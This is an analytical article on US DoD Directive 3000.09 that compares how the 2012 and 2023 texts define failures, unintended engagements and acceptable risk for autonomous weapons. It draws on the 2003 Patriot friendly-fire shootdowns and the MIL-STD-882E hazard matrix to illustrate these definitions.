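# Failures, unintended engagements and escalation in US DoD Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023

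## The directive, its versions and the two kinds of risk

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack a target without further action by a person. It has two main versions, from 2012 ("the 2012 text") and 2023 ("the 2023 text"). Both open with the aim of making failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. An unintended engagement is, roughly, the use of force against people or objects nobody meant to attack.

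The policy covers the design, testing, purchase and combat use of weapons, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has chosen. Both versions exclude cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers to the target by hand. The 2023 version also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which would seem to include software that only advises a commander.

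### What a directive is

A directive is an internal order. Under the department's current rulebook for such documents, the *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), a directive may set policy, delegate authority and assign responsibilities, and in nearly all cases only the secretary or deputy secretary may approve one. ("DoW" stands for Department of War, the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025.) Directive 3000.09 binds the armed services, the Joint Staff, the defense agencies and the combatant commands, which are the headquarters that run military operations. It binds nobody outside the department, and the Pentagon has to publish a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations to direct the public or other agencies.

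The department can rewrite or cancel the directive without a vote in Congress, because Congress did not pass it. Doing so requires internal comment and legal review, for which the Department of War allows about 160 working days once a draft exists, or fewer if the matter is urgent. A president can also order a change, as Donald Trump did on 5 June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The law of war and the statutes on the armed forces apply whatever the directive contains, but the department's leaders or the president can remove any limit that exists only in the directive.

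The 2026 rulebook limits a directive of this kind to twelve pages and allows no procedures in it. The 2023 text is about twice that long and includes a flow chart for working out which weapons need extra approval. Unless the department waives these rules, it will probably have to shorten the next version or move some of the content into another type of document.

### From 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the 2012 text on 21 November 2012. Its last section required the department to reissue the directive, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, or it would lapse on 21 November 2022. This clause was boilerplate rather than a sunset provision written for a controversial policy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directives Program* (2012) required a review of every such document before its fifth anniversary and set a general ten-year limit. It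 contains the same clause about itself, with an expiry date two months earlier.

Change 1 followed on 8 May 2017, six months before the five-year deadline. The department published it as an amended copy of its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), with a summary that describes the changes as administrative updates to titles and references. A comparison of the two documents shows that this description is almost entirely accurate. A 2014 instruction on "cybersecurity" replaces a 2002 directive on "information assurance", a 2013 policy on non-lethal weapons replaces its 1996 predecessor, and two other references get new letters. The policy section, testing rules, approval rules and glossary are otherwise identical. The summary omits the only significant change, which removed the expiry clause and left only the original effective date. The 2012 definitions therefore remained unchanged for ten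 years, and the 2012 text and the 2017 copy count as one version here.

Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary under President Biden, approved the 2023 text, which replaces the earlier one. It took effect on 25 January 2023, two months after the date in Carter's expiry clause. The Department of Defense's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, attributed the reissue to changes in the department and the world, and to the department's deadlines for updating directives. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article by the Pentagon's news service, added advances in technology to these reasons.

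Some of the 2023 changes simply brought the directive up to date. The 2012 text required approval from three officials, including the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, but the department had since split that post in two. The office that now oversees the Pentagon's work on artificial intelligence did not exist in 2012. The department had also adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and wanted the directive to refer to them.

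Michael Horowitz, whose office was in charge of the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). He said one goal was clearer language, so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would read the directive the same way. An unnamed official who spoke to Garamone also called the revision a clarification. Officials have reasons to play down changes, but the description fits the core of the policy well enough. It fits the details less well, since the 2023 text adds a working group and new duties for AI systems, and rewords a number of definitions.

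### No ban, and no "human in the loop"

The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, though many people, including senior officers, have believed otherwise. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz said in the same briefing. It requires a senior review for some autonomous weapons, meaning that three top officials must approve them before formal development and again before fielding (making them available for operational use).

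Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, collected examples of the misunderstanding for his 2022 paper on the older text, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's defenses against drones, had said in 2021 that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point". General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, had said a similar requirement for lethal attacks on people was "well within our current policies". Allen wrote that no such rule existed and that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the department's policy. It does not appear in the 2023 text either. The mistake matters in practice because the directive already allowed autonomy in Pelini's own field, shooting down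 drones, and in some cases exempted it from the senior review.

Both versions require a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is looser than requiring a person to approve every shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that people can exercise this judgment through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not control it manually. It also cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and setting. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a particular area for a particular hour, knowing what it will attack there, could meet the standard without seeing any of the targets.

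### Semi-autonomous, autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, however advanced the technology may be.

A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a soldier locks a Javelin anti-tank missile onto a particular tank and fires, and the missile then steers itself while the soldier takes cover. A semi-autonomous weapon may also track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot on its own, provided that the operator decides what to attack.

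An **autonomous weapon system**, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone has done this for decades. According to CSIS, it can circle over an area for up to nine hours, waiting for radar signals that match a library stored on board, and then dive at the source. People choose the area and the library, but not the particular radar it attacks. Ordinary software can do this without machine learning.

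An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** (called "human-supervised" in the 2012 text) is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on US Navy ships detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire. Unlike a Javelin, which needs a person to pick the target, the Phalanx fires unless a sailor stops it. An anti-ship missile may leave the crew a minute or less, so they can have little chance to intervene.

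Many writers call these three arrangements human "in", "out of" and "on" the loop, respectively, and the Congressional Research Service matches the terms to the directive's categories in the same way. The 2023 text drops the word "human" from "human operator" in its definitions, but its glossary still defines an operator as a person.

The definitions do not settle every case. The 2023 text gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a "specific target group" and says a whole model of tank does not count as one. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes an operator who sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether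 the operator or the drones selected those targets.

A weapon's category can also depend on how its owner uses it. Anduril, an American arms maker, sells a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. In practice, then, the Altius serves as a semi-autonomous weapon, but a change of procedure could make it an autonomous one.

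### A wrong target and a wider war

People worry about these weapons for at least two reasons. A weapon may strike something nobody meant it to strike, such as a civilian bus, a friendly aircraft or a radar on the wrong side of a border. A use of force, intended or not, may also start or widen a conflict.

*Escalation* is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Governments sometimes escalate on purpose, to gain an advantage or frighten an opponent. *Accidental escalation* begins with an event that no one in authority intended, such as a malfunction, a misidentified target or a shot fired without orders. *Inadvertent escalation* begins when one side acts deliberately without knowing that the act crosses a line for the other side. A *flash war* is a conflict that starts or widens because automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. The name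 comes from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices sharply down and most of the way back up in well under an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel bad trades afterwards, but no one can do the same with missile strikes.

Suppose two rival navies are shadowing each other, and one captain has set the ship's automatic defenses to shoot down any hostile drone that comes within three kilometers. On Monday the system mistakes one of the captain's own drones for a hostile one and destroys it. Nobody meant that drone to be a target, but the rival navy has lost nothing and the standoff continues. On Tuesday a rival surveillance drone crosses the three-kilometer line and the system destroys it, as the captain intended. The rival government regards any shot at its equipment as the start of hostilities and responds with a missile, so a battle begins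 even though the system worked properly and hit the right object.

The two dangers can also occur together. If the system on Monday had misidentified a rival's crewed patrol aircraft as a drone, that single error could have been both an unintended engagement and the start of an accidental escalation. If the rival's missile on Tuesday had also come from an automatic system, there might not have been time for either captain to intervene.

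The 2012 and 2023 versions of Directive 3000.09 both mention failures and unintended engagements in their first paragraph. Neither version uses the word "escalation." Does the wording about failures and unintended engagements also cover the risk that autonomous weapons will escalate a crisis? Why did the Department of Defense not name that risk in either version?

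## How the directive defines failures and unintended engagements

The directive's statement of purpose depends on two terms, "failure" and "unintended engagement", which its glossary defines. A cause produces a failure, the failure produces an unintended engagement, and the engagement has consequences. Suppose an enemy jams the radio link to an armed drone. The jamming is the cause, and the drone's inability to receive orders is the failure. The operator then recognizes the target as an ambulance and orders the drone to call off its attack, but the drone never receives the order and hits the ambulance. The strike is the unintended engagement, and the deaths of the ambulance crew are the consequences.

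Designers can interrupt this chain of events at several points. A better radio might get the order through. If the drone aborted its attack whenever it lost contact, the jamming would do no harm, and a smaller warhead might spare some of the crew. This is presumably why the goal in both versions is to reduce "the probability and consequences" of failures, not just their number.

The directive's stated purpose covers only failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", and many failures never lead to an engagement. If a software fault keeps a missile in its launcher, the result may be disastrous for the ship it was protecting, but the failure falls outside the stated purpose because the missile has not hit an unintended target. Other clauses still require weapons to work as expected.

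It is less clear whether an unintended engagement has to start with a failure. A short Federation of American Scientists note on the 2012 text described an unintended engagement as "resulting from such a failure". Those words are not in the glossary, which defines the engagement only by whom or what the force affects and what people intended. The difference is small in practice, because "failure" is defined so broadly that a weapon could hardly hit the wrong thing without one. Just Security lists hacking and unintended engagement side by side as vulnerabilities of autonomous weapons, whereas the directive treats hacking as a cause of unintended engagements.

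Neither version defines "consequences". The term obviously covers deaths and lost equipment, but it is much less clear whether it covers retaliation by a foreign government, a question that matters for escalation.

### What counts as a failure

Both glossaries define a failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or as the system's inability to perform "as intended or designed".

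The word "perceived" means the definition also covers cases where nothing is broken. If sailors wrongly believe that their ship's automatic gun has stopped working, they may start firing by hand at things the gun had correctly ignored. The drafters presumably included mistaken beliefs because people act on them. The "or" in "intended or designed" means that a weapon can match its specification exactly and still fail if the specification did not match what its users wanted.

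The glossary then lists causes of failure. Some lie in the equipment, such as malfunctions, coding errors and degraded communications. Others involve people, such as human error and faulty interaction between person and machine. Many are enemy actions: cyber attacks, infiltration of the supply chain (such as putting a tampered chip into the weapon at the factory), jamming, spoofing, decoys and any "other enemy countermeasures or actions". Jamming drowns out a signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one, such as a fake satellite position. The last item is "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", but the list is not exhaustive because it is introduced with "including, but not limited to".

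This definition is much broader than the everyday idea of a breakdown. An army that sets out inflatable tanks can make a missile "fail" even though every part of the missile works. The breadth is useful because a program manager cannot dismiss a bad shot as the operator's mistake or the enemy's trick. Both count as failures, and the designers have to plan for them. But a list that covers nearly everything gives little help in deciding what to fix first, and it includes unanticipated situations, which nobody can write tests for.

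The 2023 revision barely changed the list of causes of failure. It replaced "human-machine interaction failures" with "faulty human-machine interaction", which removed a circular use of "failures" from the definition. The important change to this entry was a new sentence explaining what it means to minimize failure.

### From "resulting in damage to" to "against"

The 2012 directive defined an unintended engagement by the damage it caused. The 2023 version changed two phrases in that definition and kept the rest.

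| Part of the definition | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the force and the people or objects | force "resulting in damage to" them | force "against" them |
| Whose intentions count | "human operators" | "commanders or operators" |
| Collateral damage | counts if it is beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and commander's intent | same wording |

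Collateral damage is harm to untargeted people or things near a target. Rules of engagement are orders about when and how the military may use force, and commander's intent is a commander's statement of an operation's purpose and desired result.

Replacing "resulting in damage to" with "against" changes whether some events count as unintended engagements. Suppose an air-defense missile pursues a friendly jet, but the pilot dodges and the missile explodes in empty sky. This is not an unintended engagement under the 2012 wording, because the missile damaged nothing, but it is one under the 2023 wording, because the battery used force against an aircraft that nobody meant to attack. The newer wording is better here because the fault that caused the near miss could later kill a pilot, so anyone trying to make the weapon safer would want to count the incident.

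Suppose a commander approves a strike on an ammunition depot, knowing that debris may injure workers at a nearby garage. The expected harm is lawful and within the rules of engagement, and the strike injures two workers, as the commander expected. Read literally, the first part of the 2012 definition of an unintended engagement covers this strike, because it harmed people whom nobody intended as targets. That can hardly have been the intended meaning, since the definition also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", and there would be no reason to single out the unacceptable kind if all collateral damage already counted. Under the 2023 wording, the injuries do not make the strike an unintended engagement, because the force was used against the depot. Both versions would cover the strike if the blast had killed twenty people, far more harm than the commander had accepted.

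So the change widens "unintended engagement" to include misses and narrows it to exclude tolerated harm to bystanders. If an operator fires at an enemy tank and the missile veers off and destroys an empty bus, the 2012 wording clearly covers the bus, but the 2023 wording might not. That depends on whether force "against" the bus means force aimed at it or any force that hits it. If it means aimed at, the bus is collateral damage and counts only if the damage was unacceptable, which the loss of one empty bus might not be.

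Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected to the new wording soon after it appeared. The group argued that the definition now seems to cover only force against unintended targets, and no longer every kind of unintended harm. It gave the example of a weapon that harms civilians indirectly by damaging civilian infrastructure. At a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023, a Pentagon official replied that the department had meant to broaden the term to include "anything that is targeted, that wasn't designed to be targeted".

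The official's reply fits the near miss, while the objection fits the stray missile. The infrastructure example is weaker. If a weapon selects a power station by mistake, the 2023 definition covers it because nobody meant to attack the power station. If an attack on something else damages the power station, the collateral-damage clause applies once the damage exceeds accepted limits. Human Rights Watch's comparison of the two definitions omits that clause. The infrastructure objection therefore applies only to damage that commanders were prepared to tolerate and the slow harm that may follow it, such as a hospital losing electricity.

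The other change, from "human operators" to "commanders or operators", makes sense for autonomous weapons, because the commander may have decided more about the targets than the operator. But the "or" is ambiguous. If an operator attacked a boat that the commander had ruled out, the 2012 definition did not cover this as an unintended engagement, because the operator intended it. The 2023 definition covers it if one person's lack of intent is enough, but not if the engagement must be one that neither of them intended. The first reading seems more natural and fits the official's aim of broadening the term, but the glossary does not settle the matter.

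Neither version explains what it means to "intend" a target that a machine selects. If a Harpy drone destroys a radar that is in its search area and matches its library, the natural conclusion is that its users intended the strike, even if the commander would have called it off after seeing the radar. A weapon can therefore do something its users deeply regret, because they specified its targets too loosely, without causing an unintended engagement in the directive's sense. One could fairly call such a loose specification a failure, because the system did not perform "as intended", but that still leaves the question of how detailed a commander's intentions have to be.

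### Loss of control and interference

Outside the statement of purpose, both versions name another danger alongside unintended engagements: "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" in the 2012 text, and unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system" in the 2023 text.

Loss of control to an unauthorized party needs separate mention because it can happen without a shot being fired. If a hacker takes over an armed drone and lands it at a foreign airfield for engineers to take apart, the United States has lost a weapon and perhaps some secrets, but no engagement has occurred. If the hacker fires the drone's missile at a school, an unintended engagement has also occurred, since no American commander or operator intended to target the school.

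The older phrase appears eleven times in the 2012 text, but only three of those passages include the words "to unauthorized parties". The other eight have just "loss of control of the system". The drafters may have shortened the phrase to save space, but read literally, the short form also covers a weapon that stops responding to its own crew without any outsider involved, such as an automatic gun that keeps firing at enemy boats after the commander has ordered a ceasefire.

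All eight corresponding passages in the 2023 text specify unauthorized parties, so they no longer cover the runaway gun. It would still be a failure, and probably also an unintended engagement, because the commander arguably stopped intending the boats as targets when the ceasefire order went out. The new phrase is wider in another way, because an outsider can interfere with a weapon without taking control of it, for example by feeding false data to a drone's sensors.

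Human Rights Watch regretted the removal of the word "control", which in its view covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to keep a weapon in check. It pointed out that the United States had repeatedly objected to the word in international talks on autonomous weapons, where many governments want a rule requiring "meaningful human control". The official at the January briefing said the department had removed the word "for technical accuracy" and because it raised questions about how control differed from "judgment", the term in the directive's main standard. The two explanations are compatible, because a department that argues against "control" as a legal standard abroad has good reason to keep the word out of its own policy, even where it refers only to hackers.

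### How much risk is acceptable

In 2023 the department added a sentence to the definition of failure to explain the word "minimize". Under this sentence, minimizing the probability and consequences of failure in effect means reducing those of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

Scharre (2023) writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, "Zero failures is not expected." Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, so he knows what the older version was for. His statement is hard to dispute for weapons in general, because any weapon that fires can hit the wrong thing. A tester who took "minimize" literally could therefore reject any weapon, and the new sentence prevents that.

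Human Rights Watch objected that never engaging targets might be the right policy for some weapons, namely those that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. It wants a ban on both, but it did not claim that a weapon could be free of risk. The dispute is therefore about whether certain weapons should exist, which a definition of "minimize" cannot resolve. Because the definition treats the mission as a given, it will seem obvious only to people who already accept the weapons.

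The definition also poses a practical problem for people who do not want a ban. A weapon whose risk is merely acceptable could be made much safer and still be able to fire. Suppose a program has reached the acceptable level and its engineers find a cheap software fix that would halve the remaining risk. A duty to minimize, in the ordinary sense of the word, would require the fix, but under the 2023 definition the program has already met this duty. The definition also gives no guidance for a weapon that cannot both meet its objectives and stay within the acceptable level. Strictly, such a weapon has not met the standard, but in a war there would be strong pressure to decide that a higher level was acceptable.

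It therefore matters who sets the level, but the glossary does not specify this. Part of the answer is elsewhere in the 2023 text, which has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre welcomed this addition as a help in deciding how safe a weapon must be before officials approve it. But the directive contains no figure for these thresholds. The clause lists them among research priorities, alongside new testing methods, which suggests that they had yet to be developed in 2023.

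For autonomous weapons that need senior review, the three reviewing officials must also check before development that the design and the plan for using it account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". Weapons that do not need the review go through the ordinary purchasing process, where other officials make the judgment. Once a weapon is in service, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent help determine how much collateral damage is tolerable at a given time. Different people therefore set the acceptable level through several decisions, and commanders may make the last of them long after testing ends. This arrangement makes some sense, because the tolerable risk is different for a ship under missile attack than on a peacetime patrol, but it also means that no single official has to state or defend the level.

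The sentence also refers only to unintended engagements. Under this definition, a duty to minimize failures does not cover a hijacking in which nobody fires. The department addresses interference in separate clauses on security and testing, but these do not define an acceptable level. Either definition may change again, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to issue an update.

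### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents in the first weeks of the Iraq war illustrate the definitions. They happened before the directive existed, but they were the kind of mistakes it addresses. The weapon in both was the Patriot, an American air-defense system that uses radar and computers to find and classify incoming objects, and interceptor missiles to destroy them.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a US Army Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the type that homes in on radar. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in what they believed was self-defense, and the missile killed both men on board the jet.

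The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles, based on missiles found worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery and a poor picture of the airspace. They had not loaded one of the IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The inquiry also criticized the rules of engagement, the planning of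 flight routes and the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

Several of these match the directive's list of causes. The missing communications equipment comes under degraded communications, the trust in the computer under faulty interaction between people and machines, and the failed IFF under malfunctions, though the IFF fault was in the victim's aircraft, not the weapon. The list does not mention the rules of engagement or the flight routes, but its wording is open enough to include them. No enemy action contributed to the accident.

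The Patriot's computer correctly applied its broad criteria for classifying missiles, and the Tornado met them, so in that respect the system performed as designed. But nobody had intended it to classify a friendly bomber as a missile. The accident counts as a failure because the directive's definition covers a system that cannot perform "as intended *or* designed". If the definition had said only "designed", the Army could have argued that its system had worked.

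It was also an unintended engagement under both versions, although one could object that the crew meant to destroy the object on their screen. They thought that object was an Iraqi missile, and no one had made a British aircraft a target of American operations. The list of causes supports this reading because it includes decoys and spoofing, which work by making someone want to shoot the wrong thing. Those items would make little sense if deliberate shots at misidentified objects did not count.

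The downing of the Tornado counts as an unintended engagement even though the crew followed the rules. US Central Command found that the crew had fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The definition mentions the rules of engagement only as a limit on collateral damage, and the Tornado was not collateral damage, because the crew fired at it. The 2012 and 2023 definitions would have given different results only if the missile had missed. The same faults would then have led to an unintended engagement under the 2023 definition but not under the 2012 one.

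Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. More people took part in this mistake. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command center, which made the same error. Seconds later another battery also saw a missile and concluded that it was the target. The reports reinforced one another, and the center ordered two missiles launched. Central Command's published summary did not explain why they had all misread the radar. This incident also fits the definitions easily, since human error or faulty interaction with the machine led to the death of someone nobody meant to attack. Involving more people in the decision will not necessarily catch a mistake, at least if they all rely on similar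 displays and on each other.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, reviewed the Patriot's record in the war. It attributed the accidents to "a complex chain of events and failures" and wrote that there was often too little data to determine their exact causes. Any policy that tries to trace an engagement back to its cause faces this difficulty. The board recommended giving operators more control, because the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

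Its figures also show how much "acceptable levels" can depend on how one calculates the error rate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, with some 60 Patriot units on the ground, so the batteries had possibly millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Two wrong shootdowns in two million sightings, for example, would be an error rate of one in a million, which would seem very low. Over the same period the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the board called the defense against them a substantial success. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory, by contrast, put the rate of friendly-fire incidents at 18 percent of engagements and called it "unacceptable". That figure matches two aircraft out of eleven engagements, if the other nine were the Iraqi missiles. The 2023 definition does not specify which of these rates a program must reduce to an acceptable level.

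## What the directive requires of design, testing and monitoring

Both versions of the directive require the armed services to test every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon and train its operators, among other work. As a result, the weapon should function as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, finish its engagements within the limits its users intended, and be robust enough to keep failures rare and their effects small. The directive does not prescribe how to design a weapon that meets these standards. Weapons exempt from the senior review have to meet them too.

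### Limits, interfaces and security

Under the 2012 directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within the time the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. The 2023 directive keeps this rule and also requires engagements to stay within the intended geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints".

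Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for enemy radars for two hours. After an hour, a strong wind carries it across a border, where it finds a radar that matches one in its library. The drone is still within its two hours, so the 2012 time limit would not stop it. Under the 2023 wording, which also covers geographic area, it has to break off the attack or consult the operator.

Scharre concludes from this clause that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography". That is correct, but the clause sets no maximum, so a commander can satisfy it with a weapon that searches for targets over a whole province for three days. The fallback also works only if the weapon detects that it has reached a limit. A drone that receives a false satellite position may attack outside its area while its software registers it as inside. If the enemy has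 jammed the drone's radio link, it cannot request operator input, so stopping is the only option left.

The 2012 text had a separate rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not, after losing communications, choose targets that no authorized operator had selected. The 2023 text omits this rule. The older rule was easier to check a design against, but omitting it probably changes little, because a drone designed to pick its own targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode, and semi-autonomous weapons with such a mode are not exempt from the senior review.

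Both versions also require controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 text adds that the display could, for example, show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. This matters because an operator who thinks a gun needs permission to fire, when it is in automatic mode, will not try to stop it until it has fired.

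Both versions call for protection against cyber attack and for anti-tamper mechanisms, which make it hard for anyone who captures or intercepts a weapon to copy or alter its parts. The protection should match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of outside interference. A missile with a range of 500 kilometers therefore needs more protection than a gun whose range barely extends beyond its own base.

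### Added duties for AI

In 2023 the department added a requirement that "relevant personnel" should be able to inspect, audit and explain a weapon's technology and the data behind it. Scharre connects this to deep learning, a method that trains software on examples and spread rapidly from 2012 onward. Engineers can read the rule that makes a conventional program classify an object as a missile, but in a deep-learning system the equivalent of that rule is distributed over millions of numbers, and often nobody can explain a particular result. The clause does not specify how good an explanation has to be, and "relevant personnel" could mean the manufacturer's engineers but not the sailors who operate the weapon.

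The 2023 text also applies the department's five AI Ethical Principles to any AI in a weapon. Under these, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Much of their content overlaps with duties elsewhere in the directive. Reliability, for example, requires well-defined uses and testing within those uses throughout a system's life. The "governable" principle goes further than those duties by requiring AI that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and a way to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. "Unintended consequences" is much broader than "unintended engagements", but the principle covers only AI, which the directive does not define. It may not cover a drone like the Harpy, which can select targets with ordinary software.

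The principles are also too general to test as they stand. The 2023 text assigns two offices to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements". A separate clause requires the armed services to use AI that is robust in real-world settings and against spoofing and other attacks designed to fool it.

### The risk matrix of Military Standard 882E

The 2023 text requires designers to follow Military Standard 882E, the department's general method for finding and reducing hazards in anything it buys. The 2012 text did not cite the standard, although it was already six months old. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original edition of 882E, defines a mishap as an event or series of events that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. Engineers list the hazards that could lead to a mishap, rate each for severity and probability,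 and use a matrix to convert the two ratings into a level of risk.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A negligible mishap causes no lost workdays, minimal environmental damage and a loss of less than $100,000. A mishap is generally "improbable" if its probability is less than one in a million.

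The severity scale covers harm to people, harm to the environment and monetary loss, but not political or strategic consequences such as a diplomatic crisis. The definition of monetary loss includes repairs, cleanup, injuries, liabilities and fines.

Suppose engineers are assessing the risk that a warship's automatic gun mistakenly shoots down a rival navy's $90,000 surveillance drone over open water. Nobody would be hurt and little would leak into the sea, so the mishap's severity is "negligible". Even if the engineers expect it to happen at some point in the gun's life ("occasional"), the matrix rates the risk as low. The rival government might respond with a missile, but the severity scale doesn't account for that possibility.

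The definition of a mishap covers only unintentional deaths. The rival would have fired the missile on purpose, so the resulting deaths would not make the mishap catastrophic, even if they belonged to the same "series of events". The scale would be of limited use even if those deaths counted, because its highest category starts at one death, so a mistake that kills one sailor gets the same rating as one that starts a war. Programs can get approval for a tailored version of the scale, but they have to derive it from the standard one.

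In September 2023 the department amended the standard to include civilian harm, according to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), a briefing by a safety analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. The new definition covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, and mentions wider effects on the services that civilians depend on, which the department considers "to the extent practicable". The amendment was meant to encourage features such as a way to abort an attack after launch. Hales lists no new severity scale and no changes concerning relations with other states. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the amended edition as the current one.

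The standard is stricter than the directive about how far to reduce a risk. Under the standard, engineers should eliminate a hazard if possible and otherwise reduce the risk to the "lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". An engineer could cite this sentence to argue for a cheap safety fix that the directive's definition of "minimize" does not require. The standard also ranks remedies, with design changes first and training and warning signs last. It advises against relying on training and signs alone for hazards in the two most severe categories.

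The standard defines an acceptable risk as one that the official in charge of accepting it is willing to accept. This definition is nearly circular, but it makes a particular person responsible. A representative of the weapon's future users must also agree before that official accepts a risk rated serious or high.

### Testing a weapon and its updates

Both versions require "rigorous" verification and validation, as well as realistic trials. Verification checks whether a system matches its specification, while validation checks whether it does what its users need. The criteria the Patriot used to recognize missiles in 2003 would probably have passed verification but failed validation, because a friendly bomber met them. Developmental tests help engineers find faults while they are still designing the weapon. In operational tests, ordinary crews use it under conditions close to war.

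The trials must include an enemy who reacts. The 2023 text specifies an enemy "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which presumably lets testers ignore far-fetched ones. This saves effort, but someone has to judge which countermeasures are far-fetched, and an enemy has good reason to use one that the testers dismissed.

Both versions also call for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Emergent behavior arises from how parts of a system interact with each other or their surroundings, and may be hard to predict from any part alone. Ten drones that each follow a sensible rule, such as attacking the nearest enemy vehicle, might all dive at the same truck and leave the rest of the convoy untouched. To look for such behavior, testers can run the weapon through many varied situations, mostly in simulation, and investigate anything odd. The 2012 text attributed such behavior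 to the effects of complex environments on the weapon. The 2023 text drops that explanation, so the requirement more clearly covers behavior that arises from interactions between weapons.

Changing software in one place can break something elsewhere, so the 2012 text required regression tests after any change that followed the first main operational trial. A regression test checks whether functions that used to work still do. For example, if programmers update an air-defense system to recognize a new type of drone, testers also repeat the old trials in which it correctly ignored airliners.

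These tests also had to identify any new "operating states" and any changes in the "state transition matrix". An operating state is a description of what the system is doing at a given moment, and the matrix records which states can follow which. A simple automatic gun might have this one:

| From | To standby | To search | To track | To fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | – | yes | no | no |
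| Search | yes | – | yes | no |
| Track | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Fire | yes | no | yes | – |

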